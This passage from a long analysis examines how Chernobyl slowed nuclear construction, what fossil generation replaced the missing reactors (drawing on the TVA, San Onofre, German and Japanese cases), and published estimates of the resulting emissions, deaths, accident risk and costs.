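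Vinichenko and colleagues tested their method using only data available in 1974, and found that it gave a good upper limit for nuclear growth rates in 2021. This was a fairly easy test, because growth was slow in 2021. The method missed the much faster European growth of the 1980s.

### South Korea and China

South Korea and China both kept building reactors after Chernobyl. South Korea has connected about twenty to the grid since 1986, mostly by repeating a few designs. It is the only country in the cost studies where construction became cheaper, and that result comes from its own utility's figures.

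China began building its first large commercial plant, Daya Bay, a year after the accident, although more than a million people in nearby Hong Kong had signed a petition against it. The 37 reactors that China connected to the grid between 2015 and 2024 took an average of 6.3 years to build, compared with 9.4 years worldwide, and the fastest took 4.1 years. Chinese plans for 150 more reactors have a budget of $440 billion, or about $2.9 billion each, but the final costs may differ.

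The Fukushima accident in 2011 later slowed China down. The government froze approvals, and the country had 51 GW of nuclear capacity at the end of 2020 instead of the planned 58 GW.

China has built many reactors, but few relative to its electricity use. It connected 39 GW in the decade to 2024, less than France did in the 1980s, although China now uses about thirty times as much electricity as France did in 1985. On average, each year's new reactors added about 0.3% of China's present electricity supply.

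The Chinese nuclear industry has discussed reaching 180 or 200 GW by 2035. China has 64 GW operable and about 42 GW under construction, so it would have to start building another 74 to 94 GW by about 2029, and it will probably miss this target too. Saturation is not limiting China's growth, since the country would need roughly 950 GW to match France's nuclear share in 2003.

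## What replaces nuclear power: evidence from plant openings and closures

Estimates of the coal and gas that extra reactors would have saved usually assume that one TWh from a reactor replaces one TWh from a fossil-fuelled power station. The true ratio, called displacement, depends on what happens without the reactor. Utilities may burn more coal or gas, but they may also build dams, import electricity, or raise prices until customers use less. A simple formula separates these possibilities:

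displacement = (1 − c) × f

Here c is the share of the missing nuclear output that customers do without, and f is the fossil share of the generation that replaces the rest. If customers do without 10% and three quarters of the replacement comes from fossil fuels, displacement is 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68.

Both numbers vary by place and decade. Since closing its reactors, for example, Italy has imported a lot of electricity from France, so French reactors supply part of what Italian ones would have. Most of the direct evidence on displacement comes from reactors that closed suddenly, because economists can compare the same power system before and after the closure.

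### The Tennessee Valley in 1985

The case closest in time to Chernobyl began a year before the accident. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned American utility, shut down three reactors at Browns Ferry in March 1985 and two at Sequoyah in August. Regulators had tightened their inspections after Three Mile Island, and both plants had safety problems. The two plants had generated about 1.8 TWh a month between them, roughly a fifth of what TVA needed. Sequoyah stayed closed until 1988, and no reactor at Browns Ferry ran again until 1991.

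Severnini (2015), in *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health*, compared the monthly output of TVA's coal plants and dams in the 18 months before and after the shutdown, adjusting for temperature and rainfall. The Paradise coal plant in Kentucky generated 0.43 TWh more a month after the shutdown, about a quarter of the missing nuclear output. The Cumberland plant added 0.30 TWh, and five other coal plants supplied most of the rest. The total increase in coal generation was statistically indistinguishable from the lost nuclear output.

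That does not prove one-for-one replacement, but the other possible responses were small. The dams generated slightly less than before. TVA kept its rates almost flat in 1985 and raised them by about 6% the next year, so customers had little reason to cut consumption.

TVA was unusually well placed to switch to coal. Coal plants made up 55% of its capacity, and many could generate more. A severe drought cut hydropower to 13.6 TWh in 1985, about 5 TWh below a typical year. TVA's coal plants generated 74 TWh that year, 9 TWh more than planned, and some of the extra must have replaced lost hydropower rather than nuclear power. Severnini's adjustment for rainfall should remove most of this effect, though 18 months on either side of the shutdown is a short period for separating its effect from the drought's.

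The study is better known for its findings on health. Airborne particles increased around both Paradise and Cumberland, but birth weight fell only near Paradise, by 134 grams from an average of 3,267 grams. Severnini suggests this is because the air near Paradise was already dirtier. In Science News' *When coal replaces a cleaner energy source, health is on the line*, he called the size of the effect "really, really surprising." The estimate depends on births in a single county and is at least twice what earlier research on air pollution would predict. The displacement result is more reliable because it comes from the output of the whole TVA system.

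### California in 2012

The San Onofre plant, between Los Angeles and San Diego, had two reactors with a combined capacity of 2.15 GW and generated about 8% of California's electricity. Its operator shut down the second reactor on 31 January 2012 after finding a leak, and neither reactor ran again. Davis and Hausman (2015), in *Market Impacts of a Nuclear Power Plant Closure*, studied what replaced the plant's output. The table shows average monthly generation from their data, in terawatt-hours.

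| Source | 2011 | 2012 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear | 3.06 | 1.54 | −1.51 |
| Hydropower | 3.54 | 2.28 | −1.25 |
| Natural gas | 7.41 | 9.97 | +2.56 |
| Wind and solar | 0.72 | 0.93 | +0.21 |
| Imports | 5.45 | 5.77 | +0.32 |

Gas generation rose by 1.7 times as much as nuclear generation fell. Because 2012 was a dry year, gas also had to replace hydropower, so this ratio does not measure displacement from the closure alone.

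Davis and Hausman isolated the effect of the closure by using hourly data from before it to see how each gas-fired unit's output changed as demand rose. For the remaining plants, losing 2.15 GW of nuclear power is much like facing 2.15 GW of extra demand, so the earlier pattern predicts which units would run more. On this basis, average output would rise by 0.89 GW in southern California, 0.30 GW in the centre and 0.94 GW in the north. Power lines between the regions could not always carry enough power, so southern plants supplied up to three quarters of the lost output in the busiest hours.

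These increases add up to the lost nuclear capacity because the method assigns all of it to gas plants within the state. The method can therefore show which gas plants ran more, but not that gas replaced nuclear power one for one. In a separate calculation based on how imports had responded to demand, Davis and Hausman estimate that imports would have replaced about 25% of San Onofre's output on average, but less than 1% in the hours of highest demand. Wind, solar and the state's other nuclear plant did not respond to demand.

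Displacement in California was therefore about 0.75 if none of the imports came from fossil fuels, and 1 if all of them did. Fossil fuels generated 67% of American electricity in 2012, and if the imports had the same mix, displacement would be 0.92. The true value may be higher, since dams, wind farms and reactors in neighbouring states were mostly already running as much as they could.

Davis and Hausman estimate that closing San Onofre raised generation costs by $350 million and carbon dioxide emissions by 9 million tons in the first year. Both figures assume that the plant would otherwise have run at full power all year, producing nearly 19 TWh, but it had averaged 16 TWh a year. At that average output, emissions would have risen by about 7.7 million tons. Emissions from California's power stations rose by 10.9 million tonnes in 2012, according to state figures in World Nuclear News' *California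 emissions rise on San Onofre shut down*, but that includes the effect of the drought.

### Germany and Japan after Fukushima

Germany shut down more than half of its nuclear capacity after the Fukushima accident in 2011. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) uses hourly data on power plants and a machine-learning model to estimate how the power system would have operated without the closures. It finds that coal-fired generation and net imports replaced most of the lost output. It puts the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

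Germany's imports are harder to classify than California's because they could have come from coal plants, gas plants, dams or reactors in neighbouring countries. Across Europe as a whole, though, fossil fuels probably supplied a large share of the replacement power, because French reactors and Alpine dams could not increase their yearly output much at short notice.

Wind and solar power are a bigger complication. Germany was subsidising both heavily, and the decision to give up nuclear power may have strengthened political support for them. If so, wind and solar farms that Germany would not otherwise have built eventually replaced part of the lost nuclear output. An analysis of hourly plant operations would leave out this effect, and so overstate how much fossil fuels replaced nuclear power in the long run.

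Campaigners often skip these questions. *Graveyard silence or calm before the storm?*, by the pro-nuclear group WePlanet, counts about 800 TWh of lost German nuclear output up to 2023 and attributes 730 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to its replacement by fossil fuels. That is 0.91 tonnes per megawatt-hour, about what a coal-fired station emits. The calculation therefore assumes that fossil fuels, almost entirely coal, replaced all of the lost output, which is more than Jarvis and colleagues found.

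Japan lost more nuclear output than Germany and lost it faster, with almost none left by 2014. Utilities burned more imported gas, oil and coal, which raised the price of electricity. *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) found that people responded by using less electricity, and that more of them died in very cold weather as a result.

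The Japanese case shows that c can be well above zero, so that displacement falls below one even when fossil fuels supply all the replacement power. Low displacement isn't necessarily good, because some of the fuel that Japan did not burn would have heated people's homes.

### Air pollution near new plants

Plant openings should be a better guide than closures to the reactors that utilities never built, but there is less evidence on openings. Makarin and colleagues, whose work on Chernobyl and politics also covers pollution, used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2020 of how much light airborne particles absorb or scatter, averaged over areas about 110 km across. They compared the readings for the city nearest each nuclear plant before and after its first reactor started, allowing for fixed differences between places and for changes common to all places in a given year.

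| Sample | Change in particle measure | Average level | Change in % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All countries, no further controls | −60.9 | 240.1 | −25 |
| All countries, with controls | −67.8 | 238.7 | −28 |
| Without China | −46.6 | 238.9 | −20 |
| Without Russia | −68.6 | 239.9 | −29 |
| Without the United States | −67.6 | 243.7 | −28 |

The controls include population, night-time lighting and temperature. All five estimates are statistically significant. Makarin and colleagues consider the estimate that excludes China the most relevant to the years after Chernobyl, because China had little nuclear power then.

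They also checked whether the air was already getting cleaner before the plants opened, which could happen if governments concerned about pollution were more likely to build reactors. They found no such trend. Particle pollution fell once a plant started and kept falling for several years, perhaps because owners added more reactors at the same site.

This test does not rule out a change that coincides with the opening. A government might close nearby coal plants or tighten pollution rules as a reactor starts up, and Makarin and colleagues suggest that China closed fossil plants more forcefully than other countries did. The effect, a fall of 20% or more, also seems too large for one power plant to cause. Traffic, factories, farm fires and desert dust all put particles in the air, and the coal plants that reduce their output may be hundreds of kilometres from the new reactor.

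The most relevant estimate depends on a small number of plants, because few new sites outside China opened between 2001 and 2020 and additional reactors at old sites don't count as openings. The result supports the view that new reactors replace some polluting generation, but it can't be converted into a displacement figure because the study doesn't measure how much less electricity the fossil plants produced. An abstract of the earlier version, by Qian, reports that nuclear capacity reduces the number of coal-fired plants. That is closer to a measure of displacement, but the abstract doesn't give the size of the effect.

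Makarin and colleagues warn against applying their pollution results literally to the 1980s. Their estimate is too high for that decade if newer plants are larger, because each one replaces more fossil fuel than an older plant did, and too low if growing demand means that new plants now mostly add to supply rather than replace fossil fuel.

### Closing a plant and never building one

When a reactor closes without warning, grid operators have to replace its output with power from existing plants. Output from dams, wind farms and solar farms depends on the weather, and other reactors usually run at full power already, so only coal, gas and oil plants have much spare capacity. Fossil fuels are therefore almost certain to replace nearly all of the lost output in the first year or two. Severnini chose an 18-month window partly because a coal plant typically takes two years to build.

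A utility that decides not to build a reactor has about a decade to arrange something else. It could build a coal or gas plant, but it could also build a dam, buy power from a neighbour, or help customers use less. Over the long run, a unit of nuclear power can therefore more easily displace less than one unit of fossil power.

Closing a reactor and not building one also affect prices differently, and may even move them in opposite directions. Davis and Hausman point out that an existing reactor's construction cost is already spent, so an owner deciding whether to close it compares only revenue and running costs. In 2013, fuel cost American reactors about $8 per megawatt-hour, compared with $25 for coal plants and $33 for efficient gas plants. Closing a reactor therefore tends to raise the price of electricity, as it did in Japan. Not building one, however, saves the cost of construction.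 Many American reactors of the 1980s were so expensive that electricity would have been cheaper if coal plants had supplied it instead. People would then have used slightly more electricity, which raises displacement.

In the late 1980s, however, the two situations were more alike than usual, because American and French utilities had ordered too many plants in the 1970s and had spare capacity. An American utility that went without a reactor could often run its existing coal plants harder, as TVA did, and put off building anything new. The Tennessee Valley result probably applies well to the United States in that decade, but less well to fast-growing Asian countries, which needed new plants of some kind.

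Old reactors may also have substituted for new ones. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl the average age of reactors in democracies rose by nearly four years relative to other countries, and they argue that owners kept old reactors running because they had no new ones. A fleet would be expected to age wherever building stops, so this doesn't show how many closures owners postponed. But if utilities had built more reactors, they would probably have retired some early ones sooner, so nuclear output would have risen by less than the new reactors produced. This matters little before 2000, when most reactors were still young.

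Each new reactor also displaces less fossil fuel as nuclear power's share of a grid's electricity grows. Another French reactor, for example, would mostly have added to exports or electric heating. Electric heating can save oil and gas in homes, but figures for power stations would not include that saving. In the exponential projections, reactors supply nearly all the world's electricity, so displacement would have fallen in this way everywhere.

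### The likely alternative in each region

Any new projects that Chernobyl prevented would have reached the grid from about 1994 onwards, so they would have replaced the fuel that utilities were burning in the mid-1990s and later. For the half-finished reactors in the Soviet bloc, this period starts several years earlier.

In the United States, the alternative to nuclear power was mainly coal in the 1980s and increasingly gas after that. A 1978 law restricted the use of gas in new power stations until Congress repealed it in 1987, and by the late 1990s most new power stations burned gas. A reactor connected in 1995 would have reduced generation from both fuels, displacing more coal in the Midwest and the South and more gas in California and Texas.

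Western Europe changed in a similar way. West Germany and Britain relied on coal in 1986. The European Community lifted its own restrictions on gas-fired power stations in 1991, and Britain then built many of them. A British reactor begun in the late 1980s would have replaced coal in its first years and a mixture of coal and gas later. Italy used oil, gas and imported electricity.

In the former Soviet Union and eastern Europe, the alternative to finishing reactors was to keep running existing coal and gas plants. Electricity demand fell sharply after 1990, so the region could meet it without the unfinished reactors. But reactors cost little to run once built, so finishing them would have let utilities burn less coal and gas. How much less depends on whether the grids and the reactors would have worked reliably through the economic collapse.

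Coal was the main alternative to nuclear power in China and India. Both had chronic power shortages in the 1980s and 1990s, so part of an extra reactor's output would have gone to factories and homes that otherwise had no electricity. This would have been valuable to them, but the reactor would have displaced less coal. Japan and South Korea burned a mixture of coal, oil and imported liquefied gas, and kept building reactors through the 1990s despite the slowdown elsewhere.

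### A range for displacement

A displacement of 0.7 to 0.95 is defensible for 1986 to 2000, but this range is a judgement based on a few cases, not a statistical estimate.

The low end comes from assuming that whatever replaced the missing reactors had the same mix as the world's other electricity. In 2012, according to Davis and Hausman, 67% of the world's electricity came from fossil fuels, 17% from hydropower and 5% from other renewables. Fossil fuels therefore made up 75% of non-nuclear electricity. If customers also did without a tenth of the missing output, displacement was just under 0.7.

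The high end of the range is close to the Tennessee Valley result, with a small allowance for hydropower and lower demand. The upper half is more likely, because the number of dams depends mostly on suitable sites and public money, and much less on how many reactors a country has. Wind and solar were too expensive before 2000 to replace many reactors.

That is no longer true, so the projections to 2024 need a lower minimum. A world with many more reactors would have had less need for wind and solar farms, and some governments would probably have subsidised them less. With displacement between 0.6 and 0.95, adding 30 GW of reactors a year since 1985 would have replaced 23–36% of fossil generation in 2024, instead of the 38% that one-for-one replacement gives. Adding 13 GW a year would have replaced 8–12%, instead of 13%. Retirements would lower all of these percentages.

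Carbon emissions depend more on which fuel replaces nuclear power than on the displacement figure. The extra gas generation in California released about 0.48 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, roughly half the rate in WePlanet's calculation for German coal. Replacing 70% of a missing reactor's output with coal (a displacement of 0.7) would therefore have caused more emissions than replacing all of it with gas.

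## Estimates of the emissions and deaths caused by the slowdown

Carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere, so a reactor's benefit to the climate grows with each year it runs. A 1 GW reactor that replaces coal power avoids about 7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. One that started in 1994 would have avoided about 210 million tonnes by 2024, compared with about 70 million for one that started in 2014.

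In the 1980s nuclear power was the fastest-growing low-carbon source, and cheap wind and solar power did not arrive until decades later. In the 50 years to 2018, reactors in advanced economies produced 76,000 TWh, more than ten times as much as wind and solar combined, according to World Nuclear News' *IEA presses need for pro-nuclear policies*.

### What existing reactors have avoided

*Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, by the climate scientists Kharecha and Hansen, estimates what would have happened if fossil fuels had supplied all the electricity that reactors generated from 1971 to 2009. It uses average rates of deaths and emissions per unit of electricity, including those from mining, transport and waste disposal.

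| Source | Deaths per TWh | Range | Tonnes of CO₂ equivalent per MWh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coal | 28.7 | 7.2–114 | 1.05 |
| Natural gas | 2.8 | 0.7–11 | 0.60 |
| Nuclear | 0.07 | – | 0.07 |

They assumed that coal would have replaced every reactor with a capacity factor above 65%, and gas the rest. Worldwide, that makes the replacement 95% coal:

deaths avoided per TWh = 0.95 × 28.7 + 0.05 × 2.8 − 0.07 = 27.3

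Reactors generated about 66,000 TWh over the period, which works out to roughly 1.8 million prevented deaths. Kharecha and Hansen calculated country by country and estimated that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths and 64 billion tonnes of emissions.

A reactor's capacity factor is weak evidence of what a utility would have built instead. Kharecha and Hansen's better argument for assuming coal is that utilities built most reactors before 1990, when efficient gas plants suited to round-the-clock generation were not yet available. If the assumed mix is two parts coal to one part gas, the ratio in the world's power supply in the 2000s, the estimates fall to about 55 billion tonnes of emissions and 1.3 million deaths.

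The death rates are a larger source of uncertainty. They come from European studies, and the true values could be four times higher or lower. Reactors prevented more than 7.5 million deaths at the upper end of this range, according to World Nuclear News' *Life-saving case for nuclear*, and under half a million at the lower end. Some Chinese coal plants cause 77 deaths per TWh even though they meet national standards.

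Sovacool and colleagues criticised the study in a published comment. Kharecha and Hansen replied in *Response to comment on "Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions"* (2013) that they had not assumed nuclear power was the only major replacement for fossil fuels, and that they had given ranges as well as averages.

According to the IEA's *The Path to a New Era for Nuclear Energy* (2025), nuclear power has avoided 72 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide since 1971. That is about 0.7 tonnes per MWh, compared with 0.96 for Kharecha and Hansen, probably because the IEA assumes that gas would have supplied more of the replacement electricity. An earlier IEA report, *Nuclear Power in a Clean Energy System*, put the total at over 60 billion tonnes, or nearly two years of the world's energy-related emissions.

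### What more reactors would have avoided

The Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's think tank, published a worldwide estimate in 2024. Lang made two such estimates in his study of learning rates. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) covers only the United States and the Three Mile Island accident (TMI). Makarin and colleagues estimated lost years of life instead of deaths or emissions.

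| Estimate | Assumed growth | Place and period | CO₂ avoided (billion tonnes) | Lives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tony Blair Institute | Nuclear share grows exponentially to a ceiling | World, 1991–2023 | 29 | – |
| Lang, linear | 30 GW a year | World, 1985–2015 | 69 | 4.2 million deaths |
| Lang, accelerating | Quadratic, with construction starts rising by 2 GW every year | World, 1976–2015 | 174 | 9.5 million deaths |
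| Poberejsky and Gex, more reactors | Reactor numbers follow other countries | United States, 1979–2020 | 31 | 1.2 million deaths |
| Poberejsky and Gex, more and larger reactors | The same, with new reactors three times as large | United States, 1979–2020 | 55 | 2.3 million deaths |
| Makarin and colleagues | Linear, about ten more reactors a year | World, 1986–2024 | – | 318 million life-years |

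All these amounts are small compared with total emissions. The IPCC's central estimate is that each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C. Avoiding the largest amount in the table would therefore have prevented about 0.08°C of warming, and avoiding the smallest about 0.01°C.

The Tony Blair Institute's scenario divides countries into three groups. In countries that already had reactors or could have built them before 1986, nuclear power's share of electricity follows its actual path until 1991. It then rises by 2.75% a year, the average for the previous five years, until it reaches 33%, twice the actual share in 2023. In a middle group that includes China and India, the share rises by 15% a year from 1996 and ends at 11%. The scenario leaves poorer countries unchanged. On these assumptions, the world's energy-related emissions in 2023 would have been 6%, or 2.1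 billion tonnes, lower.

This is the most cautious of the worldwide estimates of emissions, but it still relies on the building boom of the 1970s. The share was rising in the late 1980s because utilities were finishing old projects. If demand in the first group grew by 2% a year, nuclear output would have had to grow by nearly 5% a year, which required about 15 GW of new capacity in 1992 and more each year after. Builders had started building about 15 GW a year in the early 1980s, and the rate was falling.

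The institute's separate figure for the United States seems too low. In its scenario, nuclear power reached 40% of American electricity and stayed there, but emissions in 2023 were only 135 million tonnes lower. The country uses about 4,000 TWh a year and gets a little under 20% of it from reactors, so a 40% share would add more than 800 TWh of nuclear output. Even if that output had replaced only gas, it would have cut emissions by well over twice the institute's figure.

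Lang's linear case starts from 253 GW of nuclear capacity in 1985, adds 30 GW a year and subtracts the reactors that actually closed. Capacity reaches 1,096 GW in 2015, and the additional reactors generate 69,000 TWh over the thirty years. He assumed that each of those TWh replaced one TWh of coal power and avoided a million tonnes of carbon dioxide, for a total of 69 billion tonnes. If each had replaced only 0.7 TWh of coal power, the total would be 48 billion tonnes.

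For the accelerating case, Lang fitted a quadratic curve to cumulative construction starts from 1960 to 1976. The curve implies annual starts of 29 GW in 1976 and 106 GW in 2015. Capacity would have reached 2,366 GW in 2015, far below the 6,700 GW that exponential growth of 11.6% a year from 1985 would give. Nuclear power would have overtaken coal by 2000, and by 2015 it would have replaced all coal-fired generation and three quarters of gas-fired generation. This case departs from history in 1976, ten years before Chernobyl, so it can't be used to measure the accident's effect.

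### The American estimate

Poberejsky and Gex built a "synthetic" United States from a weighted average of other countries' nuclear programmes, choosing the weights to match the American programme before 1979. They estimate the effect of Three Mile Island as the gap between the real and synthetic countries after 1979.

| Year | Actual US reactors | Synthetic US reactors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1970 | 78 | 49 |
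| 1980 | 119 | 116 |
| 1990 | 114 | 199 |
| 2000 | 105 | 225 |
| 2020 | 96 | 284 |

The synthetic fleet did not closely match the real one before the accident, although the paper describes the match as close. The synthetic fleet gained 67 reactors in the 1970s, while the real one gained 41. A comparison group that was already growing faster would have pulled ahead even without the accident. The group also excludes countries that cut back their programmes, such as Belgium, Spain and Sweden, which makes it grow faster still.

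Almost half of the 55 billion tonnes depends on reactors becoming much larger. Poberejsky and Gex found that for each additional patent for obtaining nuclear energy in a year, the reactors started that year were about 7 MW larger. Patenting slowed after 1979. They estimated how many patents the slowdown had prevented and concluded that new reactors would otherwise have reached about 4,000 MW by 2020, compared with about 1,250 MW today. But the correlation does not show that patents make reactors larger, and they acknowledge that the causal effect is very hard to estimate. Utilities also had practical reasons to avoid such large units, since larger American reactors had already taken longer to build, and a grid must be able to cope when its largest unit suddenly stops.

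Poberejsky and Gex also overstate the capacity gap for 2020. They compare 202 GW in the version with more reactors of the usual size with a modelled 63 GW, but the country actually had about 96 GW, so the gap should be 106 GW instead of 139 GW. If their emissions totals use the same baseline, those are too high as well.

The estimates of deaths also use very different rates. Lang assumed 60 deaths per TWh of coal power, about twice Kharecha and Hansen's rate. Using their rate would reduce the toll in his linear case from 4.2 million to 2.0 million. Poberejsky and Gex assumed 40 deaths per million tonnes of carbon dioxide, whatever the fuel. That is about 42 deaths per TWh for coal, in the same range as the other two rates, but 18 for gas, six times Kharecha and Hansen's figure. Gas plants emit a good deal of carbon dioxide but few harmful particles, so a rate based on carbon dioxide exaggerates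 the deaths they cause.

### The 318 million life-years

Makarin and colleagues converted the fall in airborne particles near new plants into a gain in life expectancy with the University of Chicago's Air Quality Life Index, and multiplied it by the number of people living in the area. The result is 816,058 life-years saved per plant. They then calculated the number of missing plants from their simplest estimate of the accident's effect:

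missing plants = 0.301 × 34 countries × 38 years = 389

life-years lost = 389 × 816,058 = about 317 million

They estimate the total at 318 million, including 141 million in the United States and 33 million in Britain. Their other two worldwide coefficients would have given much larger totals.

| Coefficient | Missing reactors | Life-years lost (million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.301, no controls | 389 | 317 |
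| −0.609, controlling for country trends | 787 | 642 |
| −0.683, controlling for income per head | 882 | 720 |

The highest figure would mean that the accident prevented twice as many reactors as the world now has. Choosing the lowest was sensible, but the result more than doubles with reasonable changes to the regression, which makes it a weak basis for estimating deaths.

The calculation also mixes reactors with plants. The figure of 389 counts missing reactors, because the coefficient comes from the yearly change in the number of reactors. The 816,058 life-years are per plant, because the pollution study counts only the first reactor at each site. If the missing reactors had been built two to a plant, there would be about 195 missing plants and 159 million lost life-years.

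The Air Quality Life Index gives the gain from breathing cleaner air over a whole lifetime. But the number of missing reactors grew steadily from zero, so by 2024 they had been missing for an average of only 19 years. Most of the 318 million life-years could not have been lost by then.

A rough check with Kharecha and Hansen's death rates gives a far smaller total. If the shortfall grew steadily to 389 reactors of 1 GW each, the lost generation would total about 52,000 TWh over 38 years. If coal had replaced all of it, about 1.5 million people would have died. At ten years of life lost per death, that is 15 million life-years, a twentieth of the published figure. Even the top of their range for coal gives only about 59 million life-years.

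Makarin and colleagues say the estimate “should not be interpreted literally” and is meant to illustrate the likely size of the health benefits. According to Marginal Revolution, which brought the figure to a wider audience, the index is on the high side, but the accident almost certainly killed many more people by reducing nuclear construction than it did directly. That much weaker claim is probably right, because replacing a single 1 GW reactor with coal for twenty years causes about 4,000 deaths at Kharecha and Hansen's average rate, as many as the United Nations expects Chernobyl to cause in total.

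### A total based on construction starts

Lower and better-supported estimates come from assuming that the world added 13 GW of nuclear capacity a year after 1985, about the rate at which builders were starting reactors just before the accident. If the same reactors had still closed, the world would have had about 280 GW more nuclear capacity in 2024 than it did. The gap would have opened only after about 1990, because utilities were still finishing older projects until then. The extra output up to 2024 would have totalled roughly 30,000 TWh.

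If displacement was 0.8, and the fossil power displaced was two thirds coal and one third gas, the additional reactors would have avoided about 22 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and 480,000 deaths. The uncertainty in the death rates alone gives a plausible range of 120,000 to 1.9 million deaths.

These totals include the effects of everything that reduced construction after 1985. The studies of construction support an estimate that Chernobyl alone reduced starts by 20 to 190 GW over twenty years. A reactor begun in that period would typically have run for about 20 years by 2024, so each lost gigawatt meant about 140 TWh less nuclear electricity. On the same assumptions as before, that corresponds to 0.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and 2,200 deaths.

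The accident's effect on construction starts would then have caused 2 to 19 billion tonnes of emissions and 45,000 to 430,000 deaths, with the lower half of each range more likely. The world now emits about 37 billion tonnes a year, so this is equal to between three weeks and six months of global emissions. Reactors left half-built because of the accident would add to these figures.

### Deaths from Chernobyl

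Estimates of the accident's own death toll range from fewer than 50 to about 100,000, depending mostly on how they treat small doses of radiation. Kharecha and Hansen report that the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation conclusively attributes 43 deaths up to 2006 to radiation from the accident. Of these, 28 were from radiation sickness and 15 from thyroid cancer. The Tony Blair Institute cites a United Nations estimate of about 50 direct deaths and up to 4,000 in the long run, and rejects the figure of about 100,000 that some environmental groups give.

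The higher totals rely on the assumption that even the smallest dose adds proportionally to the risk of cancer. From 1986 to 2005, people in Europe outside the former Soviet Union received an average of 0.3 millisieverts from Chernobyl, less than two months of natural background radiation. If 500 million people each receive that dose, and a sievert adds 5 percentage points to the risk of fatal cancer, the calculation gives 7,500 deaths. Doctors could never detect these among the many millions of ordinary cancer deaths. The Tony Blair Institute concludes that the accident did not harm the health of the wider European public, but the evidence shows only that any harm was too small to detect.

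Even the highest estimate is small compared with the number of deaths caused by fossil fuels. Kharecha and Hansen calculate that nuclear power prevented about 370 times as many deaths as it caused worldwide from 1971 to 2009. Using the same assumption about small doses, they estimate that it caused 4,900 deaths, including those from accidents at work.

Deaths are a poor measure of the harm a nuclear accident does, however. Chernobyl contaminated 3,110 square kilometres so heavily that people had to leave, according to Scientific American. Makarin and colleagues report that the emergency response and clean-up involved more than 500,000 people and cost an estimated $68 billion, and that Belarus spent 22% of its national budget on the consequences in 1991. At Fukushima, the evacuation did more harm than the radiation. The Tony Blair Institute cites an estimate of 2,313 premature deaths from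 the evacuation, compared with one death the Japanese government has attributed to radiation.

### Accidents in a larger fleet

More reactors would have meant more chances of an accident. The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and two accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, released very large amounts of radioactivity. That is one for every 10,000 reactor-years. If a larger fleet had the same accident rate, then:

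expected accidents = additional reactor-years / 10,000

chance of at least one = 1 − e^(−expected accidents)

The table applies this to several projections, assuming each reactor has a capacity of 1 GW and generates 7 TWh a year. The last column uses a rate ten times lower.

| Projection | Additional reactor-years | Expected accidents | Chance of at least one | Chance if reactors were ten times safer |
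| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 GW a year to 2024 | 4,300 | 0.4 | 35% | 4% |
| 389 more reactors by 2024 | 7,400 | 0.7 | 52% | 7% |
| Lang, linear, to 2015 | 9,900 | 1.0 | 63% | 9% |
| Lang, accelerating, to 2015 | 26,600 | 2.7 | 93% | 23% |

The accident rate is based on only two accidents, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. But another accident would hardly change the comparison of deaths. In Lang's linear case, one more accident as deadly as Chernobyl would kill about 4,000 people, while the additional reactors would save 2 million lives even at Kharecha and Hansen's lower rate.

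The effect of another accident on construction could be far more serious. If one accident stopped much of the world from building reactors, a second might have done the same, and a larger fleet would probably have had a second accident sooner. The projections leave out this possibility because they assume steady growth for decades.

Supporters of nuclear power reply that newer designs are safer. Makarin and colleagues cite calculations that older reactors suffer core damage about 1,000 times in 100 million reactor-years, compared with 3 to 60 times for third-generation reactors. The newer reactors include cooling systems that work by gravity or natural convection, without pumps or operators. However, the first of them started up only in 1996, so most of the missing reactors of the late 1980s and 1990s would have been older types. The calculations also look optimistic, because Three Mile Island,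 Chernobyl and Fukushima were three meltdown accidents in 20,000 reactor-years, about 15 times the rate calculated for older designs.

The slowdown may have made the existing reactor fleet riskier. Makarin and colleagues used records of smaller accidents to estimate how risk varies with a reactor's age and generation. They found that after Chernobyl the predicted risk rose more in democracies than elsewhere, by about a quarter of the average level, because democracies' fleets had aged more. This increase is predicted from the age of the fleets rather than counted from actual accidents, and non-democratic governments probably reported fewer of their accidents.

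Chernobyl also led to safety improvements. Engineers studied and modified every reactor of the same type, and the IAEA strengthened its safety rules. Without the accident, the Soviet Union might have kept running these reactors with their original flaws, and perhaps built more of them. A projection of a world without Chernobyl therefore shouldn't assume today's level of safety.

### Waste and construction costs

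A 1 GW reactor discharges about 20 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Adding 13 GW a year since 1985 would have produced nearly 90,000 tonnes more of it by 2024, which would have to stay isolated for thousands of years.

Construction costs would have been a bigger burden. In Lang's linear case, the world has 713 GW more nuclear capacity in 2015 than it actually had. At about $4,000 per kilowatt, the average cost he gives for that year, the additional reactors would have cost $2.9 trillion before interest, or $42 for each tonne of carbon dioxide they avoided by 2015. The net cost would have been lower, since utilities would have bought less coal and fewer coal plants, and the reactors would have kept running after 2015. But reactors can also cost much more to build. According to the Tony Blair Institute, the estimate for two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia rose from $14 billion to about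 $35 billion.

Utilities could have prevented many of the deaths without building more reactors, by fitting better filters to coal plants or burning cleaner coal. Filters don't remove carbon dioxide, so there was no comparably cheap way to limit the harm to the climate.

### The limit set by electricity's share

Reactors can directly reduce only the emissions from generating electricity. According to the agency's figures in World Nuclear News, emissions from electricity would have been almost 20% higher between 1971 and 2018 without nuclear power, but all energy-related emissions would have been only 6% higher. Electricity therefore caused about 30% of energy-related emissions over the period, so even a grid with no emissions would have cut the total by only that much.

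Electricity's share has grown since then but is still less than half. In 2020 the IAEA attributed almost a quarter of all greenhouse gas emissions to electricity and more than two thirds to energy as a whole, so electricity accounts for a little over a third of energy-related emissions.

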